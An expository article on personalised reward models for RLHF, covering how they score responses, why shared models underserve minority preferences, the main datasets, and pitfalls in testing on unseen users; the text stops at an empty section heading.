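# Testing whether personalised reward models help users without leaving some groups worse off

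## Reward models, personalisation and the claim under test

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to an AI system's response to a prompt. Developers train it on people's choices between responses, then use its scores to shape how a language model, the system behind a chatbot, answers. Usually all users share one reward model. A personalised reward model also bases its scores on who the user is or what that user chose in the past, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. Supporters claim that a personalised model serves people better than a shared one. Testing this claim means finding out how much people benefit, which people benefit, and whether better scores lead to better answers.

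### From choices to scores

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training procedure that *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a general language model on good example responses. They then show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher on the reward model.

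The record of one such choice is a preference pair. To get from pairs to scores, most of this research relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.8. The gap is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that a person will pick A about 77 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 in 100. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response) over all pairs. Here, a choice of A adds 0.26 to the sum and a choice of B adds 1.46, so the choices that the model got wrong have the most effect on its parameters.

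A reward model's prediction of which of two responses a user will prefer depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change the prediction. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that choices between two responses carry little information about the scale of a person's rewards. A model's scores for one user can therefore range far more widely than its scores for another, which makes it harder to train one policy for both. Pairwise accuracy, the usual test measure, is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher, so these differences in scale don't affect it.

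Developers use the score in several ways. They can train the policy on it, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise the expected score minus β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, so the penalty limits how far the new policy moves from the old one. Best-of-n avoids the compute needed to train the policy. It samples n responses from the existing policy and shows the user the one with the highest score. The score can also guide decoding, the process of generating text, for example by favouring continuations that score well. This method can overlap with best-of-n. *PrefReward* (2026), which learns a matrix of user preferences and applies it to review writing, uses the term reward-guided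 decoding for a procedure that samples ten candidate outputs per prompt.

### Why a shared model has to fail someone

Suppose, in an example similar to one from Poddar and colleagues, that two users ask the same question and see a long, detailed answer A and a short answer B. The first user always prefers the detailed answer and the second always prefers the short one. A shared reward model gives each response a single score, so whichever answer it scores higher, it is always wrong about one of the users. Its accuracy on such pairs is 50% across the two users, and more data will not improve it. If both users contribute the same number of choices, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the answers equal scores and does not predict which one a user will prefer.

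When many people share a reward model, it fits the majority's preferences better than the minority's. Li and colleagues prove that an unrestricted shared model reproduces the vote shares in its training data. If 70% of the people who compared A and B chose A, the fitted probability is 0.7, and A scores higher than B for everyone. They also prove that this probability is further from the minority's true preference than from the majority's, and that its distance from the minority's grows with the size of the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the argument to the policy, deriving a lower bound on how far a policy trained on a single reward falls short of the best policy for a given subpopulation. Under their assumptions, this bound is larger when the subpopulation's preferences are more distinctive and when its share of the data is smaller.

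A shared model cannot satisfy everyone by randomising its responses either. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, imagine a question on which 51% of users want one response and 49% want the other. A model that always gives the majority's response leaves 49% of users unhappy all of the time, while one that chooses between the responses at random, in proportion to their popularity, leaves everyone unhappy about half of the time.

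None of this proves that a personalised model will do better. A 70–30 split in the records could mean that 70% of users always choose A and 30% always choose B, or that every user chooses A 70% of the time. The shared model fits both cases identically. Barreto and colleagues describe a game that separates them. A player picks a response, and a randomly drawn user accepts or rejects it. A player who must pick before seeing the user succeeds at most 70% of the time in either case. A player who sees the user first and knows that user's tastes succeeds every time in the first case, but still only 70% of the time in the second. The possible gain from personalisation therefore depends on stable differences between users, and a dataset full of conflicting choices may contain few of them.

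Barreto and colleagues show that if all users share the same preferences, a personalised model has no better optimum than a shared one and may need more training data to reach it. Li and colleagues grant that assuming a single preference may be reasonable on matters such as factuality and safety.

The personalised form adds one argument to the score. For a prompt x, a response y and a user u, the reward becomes r(x, y, u), and

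P(A preferred to B by user u, given x) = sigmoid(r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u)).

Here u can stand for an identification number, a written description or a list of past choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) defines the task in a way that fits most of the methods. A method starts from something all users share (parameters, prompt templates or both), adapts it with a small set of one user's own pairs, and is scored by its pairwise accuracy on other pairs from the same user. The hard case is the unseen user, whose data was not used to train the shared parts. The few pairs this user supplies before the test are the adaptation pairs, and Ryan and colleagues say there are often between 5 and 15 of them.

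### What the methods store and what a newcomer must supply

The most direct approach is to train a separate reward model for each user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that this would in theory give the best possible personalisation if each user supplied enough data. But the system has to store a whole model, or at least a set of add-on parameters, for each person. A new user's model also has to be trained from scratch, and will overfit if they supply only a handful of preference pairs.

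Learned user embeddings are much lighter. P-RLHF, the method of Li and colleagues, keeps a short list of vectors for each user, made up of a shared part and a personal offset, and puts it in front of the prompt's own vectors. The original method fits the policy directly to the pairs, without a separate reward model, but Dong and colleagues apply the same idea to a reward model. A new user has no offset yet, so the method uses only the shared part and any text the user provides about themselves. Without such text the output is not personalised, so testing the method on unseen users provides little evidence about personalisation unless the method can also learn their offsets.

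Poddar and colleagues instead infer a latent variable, a hidden vector that represents what makes a user's choices differ from other people's. In their method, variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder network turns a few of the user's pairs into a probability distribution over that vector, and the reward model takes the vector as an extra input. The system stores either the vector or the pairs needed to recompute it, and new users can be added with a few pairs and no retraining. The distribution also shows how uncertain the inference is, which the system can use to choose its next question to the user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds on this approach and also trains the policy to behave differently for different latent vectors.

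*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) describes each user as a mixture of a few shared prototypes. In its simpler version, each prototype is an ideal point in a space of responses, and a user's ideal point is a weighted average of the prototypes. The closer a response is to that point, the better it counts for that user. The system stores only the weights for each user. It fits a new user's weights to some preference pairs from that user, keeping everything else fixed. Until it has those pairs, it can use the average weights of the users already in the data.

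A closely related family scores every response on several shared basis rewards and gives each user a set of weights on them:

r(x, y, u) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … 

Say that A scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, while B scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 1 on detail and 0.5 on warmth gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0.5. A user who dislikes detail, with weights of −1 and 0.5, gives A −2 and B 0.5. (Real basis rewards are learned from the training data and may not have such clear meanings.) Barreto and colleagues call the basis rewards reward features. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, arrived at much the same design. The system stores a few weights per user and uses a new user's pairs only to fit those weights. For reward features, this is an ordinary logistic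 regression. Shenfeld and colleagues ask the user for ten responses. However, if no combination of the basis rewards matches a new user's taste, more pairs from that person cannot correct the mismatch.

Meta-learning trains a model to adapt to new users or groups from a few examples. *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) shows a transformer (the network design behind current language models) some of a group's preferences and trains it to predict the rest, for one group after another. A "group" can be a demographic group or one person. GPO stores only example preferences for each user, so a newcomer can supply a handful without any change to the network. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines meta-learning with basis rewards. Its method, meta reward modeling (MRM), learns starting weights that should adapt to a newcomer after a few small updates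 on a few of that person's pairs.

The last family of methods describes the user in words. SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, has a language model generate explanations for a user's past choices. It keeps the explanations that help predict the same user's other choices and condenses them into a written persona. The persona and a selection of informative past choices then go into the reward model's prompt, so a new user needs only 5 to 15 past choices. P-GenRM (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes a new persona and scoring rubric for each request, based on the user's past choices and any criteria the user has stated. For new users with few past choices, it also averages in scores derived from the preferences of similar users.

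Cai and colleagues sort earlier methods into those that personalise the input of one fixed model and those that personalise its parameters. In their view, the first kind is limited by a short and often uninformative context, and the second overfits when preference pairs are scarce. They make these criticisms to support a third approach of their own, but a test can check for both weaknesses.

### Four questions

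The claim that personalised reward models serve users better combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. A study may support one of them without providing evidence about the others.

1. Does prediction improve for unseen users? The basic quantity is the personalisation gain: a user's accuracy under the personalised model minus the same user's accuracy under the shared model, on the same pairs. If the shared model gets 12 of a user's 20 test pairs right and the personalised model gets 14, the gain is 10 percentage points. Chen and colleagues distinguish accuracy on new pairs from people in the training data from accuracy on people who are new altogether. A deployed system meets new people constantly, so the second kind matters more.

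2. Does the improvement come from knowing the individual? A personalised model often differs from the shared baseline in other respects as well. It may have more parameters or extra training, or its prompt may contain worked examples that convey what the task looks like. Any of these could raise a user's accuracy even if the examples had come from somebody else.

3. Who receives it? If three quarters of users gain 4 points and the remaining quarter lose 8, the average gain is still 1 point. There are several competing criteria for a fair spread, but all of them need accuracy user by user.

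4. Do responses get better, without new harm? Accuracy concerns pairs that already exist, whereas users read newly generated text. Bose and colleagues point out that the people behind an existing dataset are not available to judge new responses, so researchers turn to language models as judges, and these tend to favour the dominant preference. There may be side effects too. Dong and colleagues use the term "personalization tax" for any loss of reasoning ability, chat quality or safety that comes with adapting to individuals.

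All four answers can also depend on how a study defines a user. In one experiment, Li and colleagues took ten real annotators of Reddit summaries and replaced their choices with a rule, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. These users are perfectly consistent, like the first crowd in the game above, which leaves the most room for personalisation. Real people may be closer to the second crowd.

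### Rare preferences and demographic groups

The third question has two readings because there are two ways to divide users. One is by how common their preferences are. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) use a support rate, which measures how widely the other people in the data share a user's preferences. Users with a low support rate form a preference minority. Dong and colleagues define a minority user as one whose choices agree with the majority vote less than half of the time. Both methods identify minority users from their choices alone, without personal information.

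The other division is by recorded attributes such as gender, age, education or country. The two divisions need not coincide, and the *PAFO* paper explicitly states that the rarity of a preference is not necessarily tied to demographic attributes. A 75-year-old from a small country may want the same short, plain answers as most people in the dataset, while a young graduate from its largest demographic group may like elaborate digressions that hardly anyone else wants. Writers on the subject often shift from one division to the other. Chakraborty and colleagues, for instance, motivate their theorem with differences of race, ethnicity, age and gender, but the minority in their film-review example is a group that prefers concise text.

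In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of how AI systems can represent human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) hold that demographic labels are most defensible for defining and auditing a population, not for assuming that a group has one characteristic view. They also show how an overall figure can mislead. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer option A, a model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the correct overall share of 50%. Checking narrower groups would expose such errors, but each group would contain fewer people, so its estimate would be less certain.

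An audit that groups users by country and one that groups them by preference cannot replace each other. If a tenth of the users in every country wanted very terse answers and the reward model failed nearly all of them, its accuracy could still be the same in every country. A country-by-country comparison would then miss the problem.

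## The preference datasets and how much users in them disagree

An audit by country or by preference can find only the differences that its data contain. Any gain from personalisation depends on stable differences between users, so the people in a dataset have to disagree with each other and each have consistent preferences. Dong and colleagues devised measures of both conditions and applied them to three datasets.

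### Measuring disagreement

The measures work only where several users have judged the same pairs. A pair is contested if at least one user chose differently from the others, and highly contested if at least 30% of users went against the majority. Another measure is the share of pairs on which a user agrees with the majority vote. Users below 50% count as minority users. Self-consistency is how reliably a user would make the same choice again.

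Suppose that five users judge the same ten pairs. In each pair, A stands for the response that most of them chose.

| User | Pairs 1–4 | Pairs 5–7 | Pairs 8–9 | Pair 10 | Agreement with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | A | A | A | 100% |
| Ben | A | A | A | A | 100% |
| Chloe | A | A | A | B | 90% |
| Dev | A | A | B | A | 80% |
| Emil | A | B | B | B | 40% |

Six of the ten pairs (60%) are contested. On pairs 5 to 7 only Emil dissents, which is 20% of users, so only the last three pairs are highly contested. He is also the only minority user. Across all ten pairs, a shared model does best by always picking A, which matches 41 of the 50 choices (82%).

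The room for personalisation is the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the rate at which users would repeat their own choices. That gap is 8 percentage points if these five people would repeat 90% of their choices, and 18 if they would repeat all of them. Most of it comes from Emil, since the shared model already matches 92.5% of the other four users' choices.

The rate at which users repeat their choices slightly understates the highest accuracy a model could reach. Someone who goes against their own taste in a random 5% of choices will repeat about 90% of them, but a model that captured their taste perfectly would predict 95%. For real users, the ceiling is mostly guesswork. Dong and colleagues estimate that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, by analogy with survey research, where a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 to 0.9 is considered desirable. Cronbach's alpha is a reliability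 coefficient, not a percentage of repeated choices, so their figure is only a rough guide. They also cite evidence that people are less consistent when they have no strong views on a subject and when two responses hardly differ.

Inconsistent choices also inflate the disagreement measures. Five users with identical tastes who each slip at random on 10% of their choices will contest 41% of pairs. Eight such users will contest 57%, because more people might slip. The share of contested pairs therefore reflects both taste and noise, and shares from panels of different sizes are not directly comparable.

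### Choices by real people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRISM, the most widely used dataset of individual preferences from real people. The team surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and 1,396 of them went on to talk to language models. The team asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses per turn. Researchers convert these ratings into preference pairs. PRISM also records each person's age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, employment and country, along with a self-description and the qualities they say they want from an AI.

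PRISM has no contested share because participants wrote their own prompts and only one person judged the responses to each prompt, so its evidence of disagreement is indirect. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences differed even within clusters of prompts with the same meaning, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared beside three others. Some of this variation is noise. The slider is a demanding way to express a preference, and Kirk and colleagues cannot rule out that people sometimes picked a bad model because it was more fun to argue with. About 70% of the comparisons come from later turns, where both responses are from the same model and tend to be similar.

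*Community Alignment* is larger and better suited to measuring disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators picked the best of four responses and were told to use their own opinion. Many preference datasets instead give annotators a rubric, which pushes them towards agreement. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can compare their choices. The dataset records age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation and country.

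The same paper reports a survey of 15,000 other people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. It offered them three responses written to express contrasting values, such as a religious and a secular outlook, plus an ordinary response from Llama 3.3. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the overall distributions were similar across countries. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, the models' answers matched the values of only 41% of the people. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that put economic and physical security first.

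A dataset can hide disagreement by pairing responses that are too similar, because annotators cannot show a preference for something they aren't offered. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values", a method they call negatively correlated sampling. They tested it by relabelling PRISM's opening turns with an AI judge that always favoured one set of values. After one kind of preference training on PRISM's original responses, the same judge preferred a small Llama model to its untrained version on traditional values 56% of the time. With the more varied responses, this rose to 81%. Since the judge supplied both the labels and the scores, the experiment shows that varied responses help a model learn a clear preference, but not how clear people's own preferences are.

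Response pairs written to divide people may exaggerate how often users would disagree about a chatbot's normal output. In the survey, Americans chose the ordinary Llama response over all three value-laden ones 61% of the time, and Indians 35%. The main analysis of people's values leaves these choices out. *Community Alignment* includes one ordinary response in the first turn of each conversation, but none in later turns.

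Reddit TL;DR is an older, narrower dataset in which annotators compare two summaries of a Reddit post. The released data include a number for each annotator, and Dong and colleagues kept the five who had contributed the most judgements. Studies that use this dataset do not always use real choices. Li and colleagues, for example, used it to create simulated annotators that follow rules.

### How little each person gives, and who is missing

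The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in *Community Alignment*. Counts of preference pairs are higher because a choice among several responses yields several pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, count 57,900 pairs in PRISM and 137,000 in a balanced English-language subset of *Community Alignment* with about 770 users. The subset has nearly 180 pairs per person, but these come from only about 60 choices, each pairing one preferred response with three rejected ones. If nine of a typical PRISM user's comparisons are used for adaptation, ten remain for testing, so each one changes that user's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Dong and colleagues consider PRISM too small to model individual annotators effectively.

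The participants in both datasets are people who do paid tasks online. In PRISM, 48% of participants live in the United States or the United Kingdom, 65% are White and 59% have a university degree. All of them speak English, and none live in India or China. Of the 118 born in Africa, 91 come from South Africa, so PRISM's results for "Africa" mostly describe English-speaking South African crowdworkers.

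*Community Alignment* covers five languages, but its annotators also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the recruiting company checked their written explanations in English. Zhang and colleagues tried to match their sample to the people who use generative AI in each country, but report that they fell short. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In the Indian sample, only 4% of annotators were over 55, and 69% were men. Education was the hardest attribute to balance. Half of the French annotators had at least started a graduate degree, and only 8% of the Americans had no education beyond secondary school. The paper provides a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

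A second recruitment wave added people from groups that the first had missed, which complicates comparisons between groups. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. These annotators did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but almost all came from the second wave. An accuracy gap between education groups in this dataset could therefore reflect when and how people joined, as well as what they prefer.

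### How researchers build simulated users

PersonalLLM is a dataset in which existing reward models stand in for people. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, took 10,402 open-ended prompts, collected eight responses to each from strong language models, and had ten reward models score every response. A simulated user is a set of weights on those ten scores:

R(x, y, u) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + w₁₀R₁₀(x, y)

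The user prefers whichever response has the higher total.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of shares that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how much users differ. When α is very small, nearly all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the population splits into ten groups. When α is large, everyone has similar weights and tastes. Researchers can generate as many users as they like. Zollo and colleagues test on 1,000 and draw on the histories of 10,000 others, while Zhao and colleagues use 100 users with 20 samples each.

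P-SOUPS gives its users explicit instructions. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, defined three pairs of opposing preferences: responses a schoolchild could follow or only a specialist could, concise or thorough responses, and friendly or unfriendly ones. A language model wrote responses to fit these preferences. GPT-4 then acted as the annotator, taking one preference at a time and choosing the response that fit it better. Combining one preference from each pair gives eight possible users, though Dong and colleagues analyse the six single preferences.

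DSP, a dataset of domain-specific preferences, also assigns styles. For each prompt, it has four responses in different styles and one plain response. Zhao and colleagues assume that every user belongs to one of five preference types, and simulate 500 users with 20 samples each.

| Dataset | Users | Amount of data | Recorded about each user | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people, 1,396 with conversations | median of 19 comparisons each | demographics, self-description, stated preferences | unknown (one judge per prompt) |
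| *Community Alignment* | 3,603 people in five countries | median of 67 comparisons each | age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics, country | measurable on 2,582 prompts |
| Reddit TL;DR | the five most active annotators | 179,000 samples in total | annotator number | 49% |
| PersonalLLM | eight simulated users | 333,000 samples in total | reward model behind the user | 87% |
| P-SOUPS | six simulated users | 53,000 samples in total | assigned preference | 100% |
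| DSP | 500 simulated users | 20 samples each | assigned preference type | depends on the assigned types |

### What the contested shares mean

The 100% for P-SOUPS follows from its design. If users with opposite instructions always made opposite choices, six users in three opposed pairs would split three against three every time. The actual figures are close to this, with 98% of response pairs highly contested and each user agreeing with the majority vote on only 51–59% of them. A shared model can do little better than chance on such data, which leaves room for a personalised model to improve accuracy by more than 40 points. Dong and colleagues call the near-universal disagreement an artefact of how the dataset was made and warn that results on it may not generalise.

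In PersonalLLM, 87% of pairs are contested but only 16% are highly contested, so on most pairs one or two of the eight users dissent. Users' agreement with the majority ranges from 33% to 93%, so the dataset contains at least one clear minority user. However, Dong and colleagues used eight individual reward models as users, rather than mixtures of reward models, which corresponds to the most divided populations the dataset can produce. Their minority user is a reward model whose scores often conflict with those of the other seven, and it need not resemble any group of people.

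TL;DR is the only one of the three datasets with real choices. Of its pairs, 49% are contested and 27% highly contested, and its five annotators agree with the majority on 81–87% of pairs. If 0.9 is the right ceiling, personalisation has room to add between 3 and 9 points per person. Even that may be too high, because similar figures could arise without any differences in taste. Suppose five annotators shared one taste, chose at random on the 40% of pairs where the summaries seemed equally good, and made mistakes on 4% of their other judgements. They would contest 49% of pairs, 26% highly, and each would agree with the majority about 85% of the time. The real annotators may well have different tastes, but it would take repeated judgements to show it.

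Dong and colleagues found that personalisation produced larger gains on datasets with more room for it. Gains were largest on P-SOUPS, while nearly all methods performed about the same on TL;DR. This supports the measures of that room, but there were only three datasets, and the two with substantial room are both simulated. A large gain on P-SOUPS is therefore weak evidence that the same method would help real users.

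### The case for and against simulated users

In a simulated dataset, researchers know each user's true preferences. PersonalLLM defines them with an exact formula, so researchers can check whether a method has recovered a user's preferences or only guessed well on the test pairs. They can also use the formula to score newly written responses. In PRISM, by contrast, the only evidence of a person's taste is a few noisy choices. Simulation also lets researchers vary one property at a time, such as the number of adaptation pairs or the size of a minority. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, built altered versions of PersonalLLM and DSP to study rare preferences.

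Zollo and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard but argue that it is impractical to repeat at every stage of developing a method. They do not claim that their simulated users accurately represent people. They draw an analogy with ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs that computer vision researchers long used to compare methods. They say that telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task, but that progress on it carried over to real applications. Only tests on people can show whether progress on simulated users carries over in the same way.

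They do offer some evidence that their simulated population is realistic. They asked it questions from US opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of real Americans, using a score on which 1 means identical distributions. The population scored 0.839, higher than any language model in an earlier study. But this score compares only the overall distribution of answers, so a population can match the share of Americans who hold each opinion even if no simulated user holds a combination of opinions that a real person would. Matching survey answers is also weak evidence of matching people's tastes in chatbot responses.

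The most serious difference between simulated users and real people is that simulated users are perfectly consistent. A simulated user who prefers short answers picks them every time, so a few adaptation pairs can be enough to identify the preference. A real user with the same taste might pick the shorter answer only 75% of the time. If that user judged five pairs, there would be about a 10% chance of them picking the longer answer at least three times, and a method that relied on those pairs would learn the wrong preference. Tests on simulated users therefore tend to understate how many pairs a new user has to supply.

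The way a dataset generates its users can also favour particular methods. The PersonalLLM formula has the same form as the basis-reward methods, so these methods already assume the right kind of model for every user in the dataset. Real users' tastes may depend on the topic, the time of day or their reason for asking, which no fixed set of weights would capture.

Simulated users of these kinds also have no age, gender or country. They can help test whether a method serves a preference minority, but not whether it serves demographic groups equally. One workaround is persona prompting, in which a model is asked to choose as a person with a given description would. Zollo and colleagues object that this reduces people to stereotypes, and they found that it also produces too little disagreement. With 500 such personas, one response won a majority on close to 90% of prompts, compared with about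 half of prompts for their own simulated users.

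## Testing on users the model has not seen

Someone who has just started using a chatbot has no recorded choices, and may never supply more than a handful. A test of personalisation has to recreate that situation, whether its users are simulated or real, so it must keep some users out of training altogether. The basic design has five steps:

1. Divide the users at random into seen users and unseen users.
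2. Train the shared parts of the personalised model on the seen users' pairs. Train the shared reward model, the baseline, on the same pairs.
3. Divide each unseen user's pairs into adaptation pairs and test pairs.
4. Adapt the personalised model to each unseen user with a fixed number of adaptation pairs, leaving the shared parts unchanged.
5. Score both models on the user's test pairs, then average across users so that each person counts equally.

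Cai and colleagues used this design to test MRM, their method for learning starting weights that adapt quickly to a new user. On PRISM, they kept the 1,287 people with at least six conversations and treated half of them as unseen users. They adapted the model to each unseen user with half of that person's data and tested it on the other half. On Reddit TL;DR, they kept 40 annotators who had labelled about 3,750 pairs each, but adapted to each unseen annotator with only 50 pairs, to imitate users who give little feedback. They also tested the model on held-out pairs from the seen users, and repeated every experiment with 20 random divisions of users.

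### Ways the test can go wrong

When each user's data is split into adaptation and test pairs, all pairs from the same prompt or conversation have to stay on the same side. Suppose a user rates four answers to one prompt 90, 70, 40 and 20, which yields six preference pairs. If the adaptation pairs include first over second, second over third and third over fourth, the other three follow from these. A model that has memorised this ranking will get all three right, even if it cannot predict the user's preferences between any other answers. *Community Alignment* carries a similar risk, because each choice yields three pairs with the same preferred response. Later turns of a conversation also share its topic and earlier text. Cai and colleagues do not specify whether they kept each PRISM conversation on one side of the split.

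A related problem arises when several users judge the same responses. If an unseen user's test pair also appeared in training with other people's choices, both models already have evidence of how popular each response is, which may help one more than the other. Barreto and colleagues avoided this in their experiments on UltraFeedback, a large set of prompts with AI-written responses. They drew adaptation pairs from its training prompts and test pairs from a separate set of 985, so both the user and the test pairs were new.

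Developers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of basis rewards. Suppose they try 20 equally good settings on the test users and report the best result. If each result has an independent chance error with a standard deviation of half a point, the winner will look about 0.9 points better than it really is. That is nearly as much as MRM's lead over the shared model on unseen PRISM users. (Settings tested on the same people share some of their errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller.)

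Settings are best chosen on a third group of people, the validation users, who take no part in training or final testing. Held-out pairs from users seen in training are a poor substitute, because a setting that works for those users may not work for new ones. Barreto and colleagues used such pairs to decide which version of their model to adapt. This kept the test users out of the decision, but it did not favour versions that adapt well. Cai and colleagues chose the number of training passes using held-out data from each dataset, but did not say whether that data came from separate users.

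A single division of users can put unusually predictable people in the unseen half. Across the 20 divisions, the standard deviation of the shared model's accuracy on unseen users was 0.6 points on PRISM, where each division had more than 600 unseen users, and 0.8 points on TL;DR, where each had 20. A one-point difference between methods tested on different divisions could therefore be due to chance. It is better to compare the methods within each division and check whether the difference persists across divisions. More divisions do not make up for a small or unusual sample, because all 20 draw on the same people.

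### New pairs and new people

Barreto and colleagues distinguish intra-user generalisation, which is predicting new choices by people in the training data, from inter-user generalisation, which is predicting choices across the whole population, including new users. A model with a separate set of parameters for each known user may predict those users' choices very well but have no way to predict a new user's.

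The original evaluation of VPL, the method that infers a hidden vector from a user's choices, used four simulated raters on UltraFeedback who had also supplied the training data. Each rater cared about one quality: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. The model did not receive the rater's identity and had to infer the rater's preferences from two to eight choices, much as it would with a new user. But because it had been trained on the same four raters, it only had to identify which of them had made the choices. Barreto and colleagues ran a close copy of this test on their own reward-feature model and got 61.6%, against 61.5% for VPL, but neither figure is evidence about new users.

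Even a proper comparison of seen and unseen users can be misread, because a method that learns little about anyone will score similarly on both groups. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, every method's accuracy on unseen users was within 0.6 points of its accuracy on seen users. Most of the methods barely beat the shared model on either group, so it is more likely that they learned little about any user than that they adapted almost perfectly to new users.

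### Accuracy as feedback accumulates

A single accuracy figure covers only one amount of feedback per user. An adaptation curve plots accuracy on unseen users against the number of adaptation pairs, starting from zero. With zero pairs, a personalised model must use a default, such as the average weights of the seen users. If it already beats the shared baseline there, that part of its lead does not come from the individual's feedback. Every point on the curve should use the same users and test pairs. Otherwise, users with few pairs drop out as the number rises, and the curve mixes the effect of more feedback with a change in the users measured.

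Barreto and colleagues report the most detailed numbers, which come from simulated users. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of the prompt's words it repeats. Each user likes or dislikes each feature, which allows 8,192 different users, and always prefers the response with the higher total. The reward model, which had no access to these 13 features, learned 32 of its own from the choices of 60 training raters, then fitted weights on those 32 for each of 500 new users. The shared model's accuracy on the new users was 62.6%.

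| Adaptation pairs | Accuracy on new users | Difference from shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | −7.8 points |
| 3 | 57.5% | −5.1 points |
| 5 | 58.9% | −3.7 points |
| 10 | 70.5% | +7.9 points |
| 30 | 76.6% | +14.0 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | +15.1 points |
| 90 | 79.0% | +16.4 points |

With five pairs or fewer, personalisation made predictions worse. Barreto and colleagues point out that many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes can explain a few choices, so the model cannot yet tell which combination is right. A deployed system could avoid the loss by using the shared model until a user has supplied enough pairs, which here means somewhere between five and ten. A study that reported only the result for 30 pairs would give no sign of the problem. (That result is also the least certain in the table, with a 99% confidence interval of about 8 points either way.)

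Models also do worse when they have more to learn about each new user. A version that had to fit a small neural network as well as the users' weights reached only 55% with ten pairs and 57% with 100. Two general-purpose language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given ten of a user's choices in the prompt. Barreto and colleagues suspect that these models ignored the choices and applied their own standards of quality, which have little to do with whether a user likes adverbs. The failure may therefore be due as much to the unusual simulated tastes as to the method.

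In another experiment, Barreto and colleagues replaced the invented users with existing reward models, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. Each reward model in turn served as the new user, while the rest supplied the training data. With 50 adaptation pairs, the reward-feature model matched or beat the shared model in most cases. But the researchers had kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. The test therefore measures performance on heavily contested pairs and provides little evidence about the gain on an ordinary mix of prompts.

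All of these users are perfectly consistent, so real users would probably need more pairs before personalisation helped. Cai and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of pairs for real people in PRISM and TL;DR, and it rose steadily for every method they included. LoRe, one of the basis-reward methods, improved noticeably only when it had many pairs. MRM was the most accurate throughout, and its lead was largest when pairs were very scarce, as its learned starting weights should allow.

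The way a system obtains its pairs also affects the curve. Most tests draw them at random from a user's past choices, but a deployed system could ask questions chosen to be informative. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, do this without any training on other users. Their method generates a pool of responses to the user's current prompt, then repeatedly asks the user to compare the apparent favourite with the response that might beat it by the most, given the answers so far. To finish quickly, the method assumes every answer is correct, so one mistaken answer can rule out the right response. Ten such questions may reveal more about what the user wants for the current prompt than ten random pairs about other topics, but they reveal less about what the user will want later. Two adaptation curves are comparable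 only if both methods received their pairs in the same way.

### People who give little feedback

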